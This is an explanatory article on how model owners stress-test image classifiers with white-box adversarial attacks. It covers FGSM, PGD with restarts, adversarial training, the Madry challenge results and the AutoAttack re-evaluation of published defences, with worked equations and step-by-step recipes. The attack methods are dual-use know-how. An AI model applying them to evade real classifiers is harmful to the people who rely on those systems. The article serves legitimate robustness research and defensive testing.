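# How model owners find weaknesses in image classifiers when they have full access to the model

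## What full access lets a tester measure

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "red fox" or the handwritten digit "3". Developers train it on labelled pictures and then measure its accuracy on a separate test set. A classifier can score well on that test set and still fail on pictures that are blurred, of a kind that is rare in the test set, or changed too slightly for a person to notice. It can also fail when a picture lacks an incidental cue, such as a typical background, that went along with the class during training. The classifier's owner is well placed to look for these failures because the owner has white-box access, which means being able to read the model's architecture and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and to compute gradients through it.

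### Images, logits and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, has 28 rows of 28 grey pixels, so it is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel, so a 224 by 224 colour image is a list of 150,528 numbers.

The classifier is a function that takes an image's list of pixel values and returns one number for each class. These raw scores are called logits, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. A formula called softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

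Developers mostly measure how wrong an answer is with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.41 if the first of those three classes is correct and 2.41 if the third is. It grows without limit as the probability given to the correct class approaches zero.

To lower this loss during training, a procedure called backpropagation computes how the loss changes with each weight, and the training program then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A tester can hold the weights fixed and use the same procedure to compute how the loss changes with each number in the image's pixels. The results form the input gradient, which has one entry for each of those numbers. An entry of +0.5 means that brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.005.

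Suppose each pixel's entry in the loss gradient is either +0.5 or −0.5 for a 784-pixel image of a digit. Shifting one pixel by 0.01 changes the loss by only about 0.005. If a tester shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its gradient entry's sign, the loss rises by about 3.9, as long as the gradient stays roughly constant over that distance. If the tester instead shifts each pixel up or down at random by the same amount, the effects mostly cancel, and the loss typically changes by about 0.14.

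In 2013, two groups reported how much the direction of a change to an input matters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used a numerical optimiser to search for small changes that made a network misclassify an image. The network's accuracy was 0% on their altered digits, against 51% on digits with much heavier random noise. Independently, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first published in 2013, followed the gradient of a simpler classifier until it labelled a "3" as a "7", then applied the method to detectors of malicious PDF files. Spammers had long used the same idea, rewording messages to get past filters, as *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) took the 2013 results to suggest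 that image classifiers with excellent test scores were not learning the concepts that determine the correct label.

### What access adds to queries

A tester without white-box access can only send images and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out which tests each level of access permits. Queries alone are enough to measure accuracy on any labelled test set, and to run both hand-made attacks and automated attacks that work without gradients. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models this way, using no gradients, on images altered with noise, blur, overlaid geometric masks and changes of artistic style.

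Gradients greatly reduce the computation needed to find small changes that cause errors. The simplest way to estimate an input gradient from queries is to alter one number at a time and query the model after each change. For the colour picture above, that takes 150,528 extra queries. The owner can compute the gradient with one forward pass and one backward pass through the model. Better query methods need far fewer queries, but Casper and colleagues describe many of them as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box attacks.

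The owner can also read activations, the intermediate numbers that the model's layers compute on the way to the logits. Activations can show whether the model represents an incidental cue, and a tester can perturb them directly instead of perturbing pixels. Access to the weights also allows retraining. Several of the models that Zimmerli and colleagues compared had no classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the researchers froze the existing layers and trained a new final layer. They also trained three copies of a standard network, ResNet50, further on ImageNet pictures, half of which had masks. The copies became more robust to masks of other shapes but not to masks in other colours, which the researchers could not have learned by querying the original network.

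Queries still have one advantage, because their results reflect how the system behaves in use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues this in defending black-box access as the minimum for any audit. A suspicious pattern in an inner layer counts as a failure only if it changes the model's answer.

### Norms, budgets and threat models

Testers could make any classifier fail if they could change an image without limit, but the failure wouldn't show a weakness, because enough editing turns a 3 into a real 7. Testers therefore measure the size of a change with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original and changed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

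In an image of three grey pixels, a change of (0.02, −0.02, 0.01) has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.02 and an ℓ2 norm of √(0.0004 + 0.0004 + 0.0001) = 0.03. A change of (0.03, 0, 0) has a norm of 0.03 under both measures. A perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest norm that a test allows. An ℓ2 budget of 0.03 allows both changes, but an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 allows only the first. The ℓ∞ norm thus permits small changes to every pixel at once, while the ℓ2 norm lets an attacker concentrate the whole change in a few pixels.

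The budget is one part of a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). The attacker's knowledge may range from the full weights to only the predicted label, and capabilities are usually defined by the norm and the budget. A robustness claim that doesn't specify these is hard to test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim, which is 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.031 (about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file) against an attacker with full white-box access.

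How much protection an owner gets from keeping the weights secret varies from case to case. In the PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute classifier on only 100 samples labelled by the target, and attacks prepared on the substitute evaded the target almost as often as attacks with full knowledge. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) found that attacks carried over from other models were generally ineffective against classifiers of ballot marks. Square Attack was the most effective query-only method on five of the eight models in that study, but it needs the model's scores and not just its labels. A query-only result therefore depends heavily on which outputs the attacker can see. Carlini and colleagues recommend the white-box assumption because robustness to an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness to one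 with less, but not the reverse.

Researchers who use norm budgets acknowledge that these budgets match real threats poorly. For example, a rotated picture is far from the original by either norm, though a person barely notices the difference. But they argue that a model that fails within a tiny budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic changes too.

### Accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that it still classifies correctly after the attacks in the test. Attack success rate is the share of images classified correctly before the attack that the model misclassifies after it.

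Suppose a tester has 1,000 images. The model classifies 900 correctly when they are clean, and 620 of those remain correct under attack. Clean accuracy is 90%, robust accuracy is 62%, and the attack success rate is 280 out of 900, or 31%. A report that gives "31%" and another that gives "62%" may therefore describe the same test. The success rate excludes the 100 images that the model got wrong from the start, so errors that the attack did not cause aren't counted. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) imposes the same condition for the same reason.

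Sometimes a tester has only the altered images and must estimate the attack's success rate from the drop in accuracy between two separate sets of images. Zimmerli and colleagues tested this method on 684 model-attack pairs and found that its estimates were 3.09 percentage points too low on average, because the models correctly classified some images after alteration that they had misclassified before.

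When a tester runs several attacks, an image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every one. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, the model classifies 700 correctly under one attack and 690 under another. If 70 of those 690 are misclassified under the first attack, robust accuracy is 62%.

The budget matters as much as the attacks do. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* for reporting robust accuracy as a curve over many values of ε, because two models' curves can cross. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, 17 defended models moved at least five places in an ℓ2 ranking when the budget changed.

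### Four kinds of weakness

Attacks expose worst-case failures, and other weaknesses need other tests. A successful attack shows that some change within the budget alters the classifier's answer, even if a camera would almost never produce that change.

Ordinary degradation, or corruption, comes from fog, sensor noise, motion blur or heavy compression. Nobody chooses these changes to cause an error, so the natural measure is average accuracy over many degraded images. A tester can apply the corruptions without access to the model's internals.

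A model can also fail on a group of unaltered images that share a property. Researchers call such a group a slice. For example, if a test set has 950 daytime scenes and 50 night scenes, and the model classifies 880 of the daytime scenes and 20 of the night scenes correctly, its clean accuracy is 90% but its accuracy at night is 40%. This gap is easy to measure once someone has labelled the night scenes. Finding groups that nobody thought to label is harder. Activations can help, because images that the model treats similarly tend to produce similar activations.

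Reliance on the wrong feature is harder to detect because it may not lower accuracy on any part of the test set. If every picture of a cow has grass in it, a model that detects grass scores as well as one that detects cows. The tester has to separate the shortcut from the object, by removing the grass or finding pictures of cows on a beach, or look inside the model for evidence of which feature it uses. Similarly, Casper and colleagues note that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reach its answers in a biased way. A trojan is a shortcut that someone deliberately plants during training so that a trigger forces a chosen wrong answer.

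Passing one of these tests does not mean a model will pass the others. Carlini and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims an image model is generally robust test it on rotations, common corruptions and random noise in addition to the usual attacks.

### Why a failed search proves little

One misclassified image, altered within the perturbation budget, proves that the weakness exists, and anyone can check it. Even a weak attack can be enough to find one. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step along the signs of the input gradient, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) states that a model that fails against it is not robust in any meaningful sense.

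A failed search for an altered image that fools the model is much weaker evidence than a successful one. In the example above, each of the 280 broken images has an altered copy as proof, but the other 620 have only survived one attack, and a better attack might break 200 more. The true accuracy under the worst allowed change is therefore at most 62%, and the test sets no lower limit on it. Scionis and colleagues note that a high robust accuracy may reflect a strong defence or simply a weak attack.

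Random testing is especially likely to miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Using gradients makes success far more likely, but it can fail too. In one of the first studies, Biggio and colleagues attacked their PDF detectors and found that adding five to ten keywords almost always fooled linear classifiers, while neural networks seemed much more robust. The networks' output was nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards known harmless files, evasion became much more likely, even though the networks were unchanged. Later work uses the term gradient masking for cases where errors exist nearby but the gradients do not lead to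 them.

A failed search is more informative if the tester has checked that the attack works. Carlini and colleagues suggest running it on a similar model without the defence, and increasing the allowed change to each image until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. If accuracy never falls that far, the fault is probably in the attack. They also compare gradient attacks with query-only attacks, which should do worse. If a query-only attack does better, that is strong evidence of gradient masking. Even a search that passes these checks may have missed a weakness. To rule that out, a tester needs a mathematical proof covering every allowed change, and current proofs cover only the particular images to which the tester applies them.

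## Gradient attacks on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenge models

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) described a way to train image classifiers to withstand small deliberate changes to the images. They then invited anyone to attack two classifiers trained this way. One classifies MNIST digits, and attackers may change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The other sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, and attackers may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

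At first the group published the training code and architecture but kept the weights secret, so attackers had to prepare altered images on other networks and hope they would also fool the hidden one. The best of these attacks reduced accuracy to 92.76% on MNIST (*mnist challenge*, 2017) and 63.39% on CIFAR-10 (*cifar10 challenge*, 2017). After the group released the weights in late 2017, one run of a standard gradient attack reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 47.04%.

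### One step along the gradient

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced in 2014. As an example, a toy classifier multiplies three pixel values by the weights 2, −3 and 1, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), the score is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the output is "yes".

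The gradient of this score is the list of weights. To lower the score with a budget of ε = 0.15, an attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the pixel with the negative one. The new input is (0.35, 0.35, 0.25), its score is 0.70 − 1.05 + 0.25 = −0.1, and the answer flips to "no". The score fell by 0.15 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.9, which is the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values. No change within the budget lowers the score more, so FGSM is exact for a linear score.

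As with the 784-pixel digit described earlier, small shifts add up over many pixels. With 784 weights of the same average size, the sizes sum to 1,568, so a budget of about 0.0006 per pixel, roughly a seventh of one brightness step, is enough to lower the score by 0.9. A larger image may also have a larger clean score, but positive and negative contributions partly cancel in that score, whereas the attacker shifts every pixel in the direction that lowers it.

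For a neural network, the attacker uses the input gradient of the loss and moves uphill:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss. Because a network is not linear, the gradient at the original image describes the loss well only close to that image, and one large step can fail to cause an error even when one is possible. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues measured an accuracy of 95.2% on clean images, 32.7% under FGSM, and 3.5% under a 20-step attack with the same limit on the size of the change.

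### Many small steps

The multi-step attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The name is a convention, since the attack climbs the loss. It works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding to each pixel a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of its gradient entry's sign.
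4. Project the result back into the budget: if a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, return it to the limit.
5. Clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1, so that the result is still an image.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, then restart from a new random point.

The image counts as broken if any run produces a misclassified version. In symbols, with Π for the projection and clipping, each step is

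xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Suppose a pixel was originally 0.5, the budget is 0.3 and the step size is 0.01. If the pixel has reached 0.795 and the gradient is positive, the step takes it to 0.805 and the projection returns it to 0.8. A pixel that was originally 0.9 could rise to 1.2 under the budget alone, but clipping limits it to 1.

The step size multiplied by the number of steps is the farthest the search can move a pixel. In a later revision of their paper, Mądry and colleagues took 100 steps of 2.5ε/100 each, for a total of 2.5ε. The allowed range is 2ε wide, so a pixel can cross from one edge to the other. Their original MNIST setting of 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel only 0.4 in a range 0.6 wide.

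Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) found in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that a common recipe with a constant step size of about ε/10 was never the best on any dataset or model they had tried over a year. They prefer to start with large steps, then divide the step size by ten halfway through the attack and again three quarters of the way through. Some later attacks adjust the step size automatically.

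Running an attack for more steps lowers accuracy much more on some models than on others. *ME-Net* (2019) reports 47.2% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 model with Mądry's training after 7 steps, 45.6% after 20 and 45.0% after 1,000. One version of the paper's own defence, which processes images before classifying them, scored 67.3% after 7 steps and 51.9% after 1,000. Its lead over the model with Mądry's training therefore shrank from about 20 points to about 7.

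Restarts matter because a gradient search moves from its starting point to a nearby maximum of the loss, which may not be the highest one. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with an image made of a single number. Raising the number brings one wrong class closer to the correct class without overtaking it, while lowering the number makes another wrong class overtake. The attack maximises the margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct logit. A search that starts in the upper half of the allowed range moves to the upper edge and fails. Each random start therefore succeeds half the time, and at least one of two starts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%.

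The MultiTargeted attack runs a separate search for each wrong class. On a linear model, one run per wrong class always finds an error if one exists. In a million trials on random three-class linear models, ordinary PGD with two restarts found 96.16% of the possible errors. It found 92.39% when only one wrong class was within reach. Good classifiers tend to have few wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD is most likely to miss errors on the models that are hardest to attack.

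### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as a single objective:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes, and E is the average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. The developer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the loss is small for every allowed change, no allowed change can fool the model.

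The training program takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each, and updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered versions. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss function is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Under those conditions, the gradient at the worst-case image gives a direction for changing the weights that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

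To check whether PGD was missing images with much higher loss, the group ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of five test images per dataset. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were close together, with no outliers. The group therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might still exist.

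The network's robustness depended heavily on the attack used in training. When the group trained a wide CIFAR-10 network against FGSM, its accuracy was 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. FGSM produces such a narrow range of altered images that the network had learned to handle only those. An owner who tested the network with the same attack used in training would have concluded that it was almost perfectly robust. The network that the group trained with 7-step PGD had 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack.

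Training against PGD lowered accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 model scored 87.3% on them, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. The drop on MNIST was small, from 99.2% to 98.8%. The MNIST model's accuracy was 89.3% under the strongest attack in the original paper, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. Very small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image.

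### How far later attacks lowered the scores

Once the weights were public, researchers competed to lower the two scores, and some of the gains came from better starting points. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, noticed that random changes to the pixels barely alter a robust model's logits, so random restarts begin with nearly the same output. They chose a random direction in logit space, took two gradient steps to push the output that way, and began PGD from there. On a robust CIFAR-10 model, the average distance between the starting points' logits rose from 0.38 to 6.41.

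The table gives the accuracy that each attack left on the challenge models, out of 10,000 test images.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (2017) | 96.36% | 55.55% |
| PGD, one run (2017) | 92.52% | 47.04% |
| PGD with 50 restarts on MNIST (2017), 10 on CIFAR-10 (2018) | 89.62% | 45.21% |
| Tuned PGD, Gowal and colleagues (2019) | 88.21% | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted combined with PGD, Gowal and colleagues (2019) | 88.36% | 44.03% |
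| PGD with diversified starts, Tashiro and colleagues (2020) | 88.13% | 44.00% |
| Guided Local Attack (2021) | 88.00% | no entry |

These figures are out of date. Both models date from 2017, and the group stopped accepting MNIST entries in May 2022. By 2019, Gowal and colleagues had measured 53.07% for a CIFAR-10 model trained by a different method, at nearly the same budget.

The record supports the conjecture fairly well for these two models. Nearly four years of new attacks broke only 162 more MNIST images than PGD with 50 restarts had broken in 2017, and the best CIFAR-10 attack in the table broke 121 more images than PGD with 10 restarts. A single PGD run was much less reliable, missing 452 MNIST images that the last attack broke.

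Much of the later progress was in reducing computation. Tashiro and colleagues lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 44.00% with 3,000 gradient steps per image, where MultiTargeted had used 180,000 to reach 44.03%. On MNIST, restarts mattered more than the choice of loss, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to the model being far from linear near test images. The query-only Square Attack lowered accuracy on MNIST to 88.25%, further than several of the gradient attacks did, which is a sign of gradient masking.

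### The smallest change that works

PGD searches for a change that causes an error within a fixed budget, while minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest change that causes one. In the three-pixel example, the score of 0.8 reaches zero when the ℓ∞ budget is 0.8/6, or about 0.133, so a budget of 0.13 would have failed where 0.15 succeeded. The smallest ℓ2 change is the straight-line distance to the boundary, 0.8/√(4 + 9 + 1), or about 0.214. The attacker reaches the boundary by changing each pixel in proportion to its weight, here by (−0.114, 0.171, −0.057).

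DeepFool, a 2016 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, applies this calculation to networks. It treats the network as linear around the current image, moves the image to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the network's answer changes. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the squared ℓ2 size of the change plus a constant times a penalty that stays positive until the model makes a mistake. The attacker tries several constants, because a small one may never cause an error and a large one leads to a bigger change than necessary.

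Tashiro and colleagues ran this attack on both challenge models. The smallest changes they found that fooled the models averaged 2.25 on MNIST and 0.67 on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 0.67 moves each number by about three brightness steps. These averages are upper limits, because the attack can miss smaller changes that would also work. With ordinary random starts, the CIFAR-10 average was 0.71.

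A list of the smallest change that breaks each image also gives the model's accuracy at every budget. Suppose a model misclassifies one of five images from the start, and the smallest changes that break the other four are 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.11. Accuracy is 80% with no change, 60% at a budget of 0.03, 20% at 0.06 and zero at 0.12. Attacks with a fixed budget can produce the same accuracy curve if they are run at different budgets. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack works on each image. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares attacks at a series of budgets under three norms, including on models trained to resist only one of them.

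Such a curve can expose a faulty test. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so they take the reported accuracy as evidence that testing with FGSM alone is unreliable.

As the attack budget grows, accuracy declines smoothly on the CIFAR-10 challenge model, but on the MNIST model it stays high up to 0.3, the budget used in training, and drops sharply soon after. This may be because training left only three of the 32 filters in the MNIST model's first layer in use, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters act as thresholds, outputting zero for any pixel darker than a set level, so small changes to dark pixels have no effect. When the group built such features in by hand without adversarial training, PGD fooled the model on every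 test image.

In the group's own ℓ2 test, PGD found almost no errors on the MNIST model, even at a budget of 4.5, where the changes were large enough to alter which digit a person would see. In the revised paper, Mądry and colleagues reported that an attack using only the model's decisions found far more errors, and concluded that PGD had greatly overstated the model's ℓ2 robustness. They suspect that the thresholds masked the gradients. The model was still more robust to ℓ2 changes than one with ordinary training.

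### Watching the attack step by step

A PGD run produces a sequence of images, and a tester with white-box access can record the loss and gradient at each one. In an unreviewed single-author preprint from 2026, Durgule tested whether these records can be used to tell how robust a model is. The experiment used three copies of a small network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. One copy was trained normally, and the other two were trained adversarially with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For each model, Durgule recorded a 20-step path for each of 3,000 correctly classified images.

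Under a full attack with three restarts, the ordinary model scored zero at both budgets. The model trained at 0.1 scored 73.0% at a budget of 0.1 but only 8.4% at 0.2, while the model trained at 0.2 scored 75.3% and 68.2%. The loss curves of these two trained models looked alike, however, ending at average losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule also measured how closely each gradient's direction matched the previous one's, on a scale from −1 to 1. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the more robust model trained at 0.2, so steady gradients did not indicate robustness.

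The models differed most clearly in the number of steps before the first error. The ordinary model misclassified most images at the first step. For the model trained at 0.1, the first errors were scattered along the path, and the model trained at 0.2 still classified many images correctly at the end.

The evidence for that ranking is weak. Durgule plotted the paths at a budget of 0.1, where the two adversarially trained models are almost equally accurate, so their loss curves should look similar. According to the preprint's accuracy figures, about 85% and 89% of the images that each model classified correctly are still classified correctly after the full attack at that budget. Any difference in when the models fail therefore comes from a small share of the images, and the preprint gives no counts. The share of images still classified correctly after all 20 steps is also nearly the same as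 robust accuracy, which the tester has already measured.

### Whether tiny changes matter

Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that attacks within a small norm budget are unrealistic, because few real attackers need to keep every pixel so close to an existing image. Someone who wants a camera to miss a road sign can cover it. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) describes an attack on the MNIST challenge model, suggested by the model's threshold filters, that adds the same amount to every pixel, which mostly changes the background colour. A person can often still read a digit on a grey background, but the challenge's budget excludes offsets above 0.3.

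A norm budget, which limits how much an attacker can change an image, allows a precise test of worst-case behaviour. Mądry and colleagues defined the allowed changes before training or testing, because a defence built against particular attacks leaves it unclear what else it can withstand. They chose the ℓ∞ norm as a rough stand-in for what looks similar to a person, and called for better measures. Fixing the allowed changes also lets independent researchers check each other's results. The challenge's software verified that each submitted image stayed within 0.3 of the original, so entries from 2017 and 2021 can be compared.

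The MNIST model's score of 88% is among the most thoroughly tested figures of its kind, but it applies only to changes of up to 0.3. Accuracy drops sharply for slightly larger changes, which a real attacker would have no reason to avoid.

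## AutoAttack and the re-testing of published robust models

The two challenge models went through years of public attacks, but few published defences get that much attention. Researchers who propose a defence usually measure its robust accuracy themselves, with attacks and settings they choose. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested over 50 classifiers from 35 papers with a fixed suite of four attacks, which they named AutoAttack.

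Of these classifiers, 49 were deterministic, meaning that they always give the same answer for the same image. AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had published for 48 of them. The drop was larger than 10 percentage points for 13 models and larger than 30 points for 8. The one exception had a robust accuracy of 52.84% under AutoAttack, compared with a published 52.81%. Its developers had used a test that took far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Croce and Hein also obtained nine results for classifiers that add randomness to their computations. All nine were below the published figures, seven by more than 10 points.

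Some published figures came from only part of a test set, which could explain a difference of a point or two but not one of 30. The re-test also changed which defences looked best. Among 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers tested at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the two highest claimed robust accuracies fell from 68.7% and 66.9% to 36.45% and 26.93%. The 2017 model by Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, and seven models with higher claims ended up below it.

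In some of the papers, the researchers had tried to follow the published advice on testing defences. Croce and Hein think the tests still went wrong because the usual attacks need tuning for each new defence. They traced many failures of PGD, the multi-step gradient attack, to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, and changed both.

### A step size that adjusts itself

Their version of PGD is called Auto-PGD, or APGD, and the tester chooses only the number of steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. Each move also has some momentum, which means that it keeps part of the previous move:

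xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 · (z − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

Here z is the point to which ordinary PGD would move next, and Π again returns the result to the allowed range.

APGD halves its step size at set checkpoints if either of two conditions holds. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the early phase with large steps is the longest. The first condition is that fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. For example, at least 15 of the 19 steps between the checkpoints at 22 and 41 must raise the loss to keep the step size as it is. The second condition is that the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there. After each halving, the search continues from the best point it has found.

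Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD reduced accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy at 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the best single version of PGD. Replacing the cross-entropy loss as well lowered APGD's average to 48.53%.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

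Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by ten doesn't change any of its predictions, but it can make the cross-entropy loss useless to an attacker. The gradient of that loss is

(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

where z stands for the logits, p for the probabilities and y for the correct class. Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class first. The probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the gradient of the correct logit has a weight of −0.133. With logits of 50, 30 and 10, the correct class has a probability within about two billionths of 1, and that weight nearly vanishes. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the gradient's signs, so a tiny gradient can still guide it. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and once they round the gradient to zero, the attack has no direction to follow.

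Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For logits of 5, 3 and 1, this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives −(50 − 30)/(50 − 10), which is also −0.5, but changes the margin loss from −2 to −20. DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the model is correct and becomes positive when the model is wrong.

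A CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019 shows how much the choice of loss can matter. The model classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. APGD lowered its accuracy only to 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss, but to 41.16% with the DLR loss. Testing with cross-entropy therefore made the model look almost as robust as testing with a completely flat loss would have. Ordinary PGD also became much more effective when Croce and Hein divided the model's logits by a constant before computing the cross-entropy loss.

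AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which aims at one wrong class at a time. It replaces the highest wrong logit with the target's logit, and the third-highest logit with the average of the third and fourth. Without the second change, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the target ranked third, leaving the attack no gradient to follow. Because the targeted form uses the fourth-highest logit, it needs at least four classes, so owners of classifiers with two or three have to use a different loss.

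### FAB, Square Attack and the combined result

AutoAttack runs APGD with cross-entropy once for 100 steps. It then runs APGD with targeted DLR for 100 steps against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image.

FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, looks for the smallest change to an image that causes an error, moving step by step towards an estimated class boundary as DeepFool does. It follows gradients of the logits instead of a loss, which helps on some models with gradient masking. Considering every class at each step takes more computation as the number of classes grows, so AutoAttack uses a version that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

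Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image, queries the model, and keeps a change if it moves the scores closer to a misclassification. In AutoAttack, it can use up to 5,000 queries per image.

The table shows the robust accuracy of five of the models under each attack alone and under all four combined. The models by Xiao and colleagues and by Zhang and Xu are from 2020.

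| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 90.25% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% | 68.7% |
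| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks, since a single success disproves robustness. Averaging the attacks' results would let a failed attack raise the score, as FAB would have done on Xiao and colleagues' model, where it did not break a single image.

Attacks can also leave a model with similar accuracy while causing it to misclassify different images. Square Attack alone left Xiao and colleagues' model at 20.44% accuracy, and the gradient attacks caused errors on another 194 of the 10,000 test images. APGD with the DLR loss was the most dependable attack in the suite. It was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best attack on any model, while APGD with cross-entropy was once 89 points behind. But on all nine MNIST models, Square Attack did best or tied for best, which is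 a sign of gradient masking.

AutoAttack's results are close to those of attacks that researchers refined on the challenge models for years. It reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 44.04%, compared with 44.00% for the best specialised attack, but on MNIST it failed on 50 images where the best attack succeeded. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for new defences.

### Building and comparing attack suites

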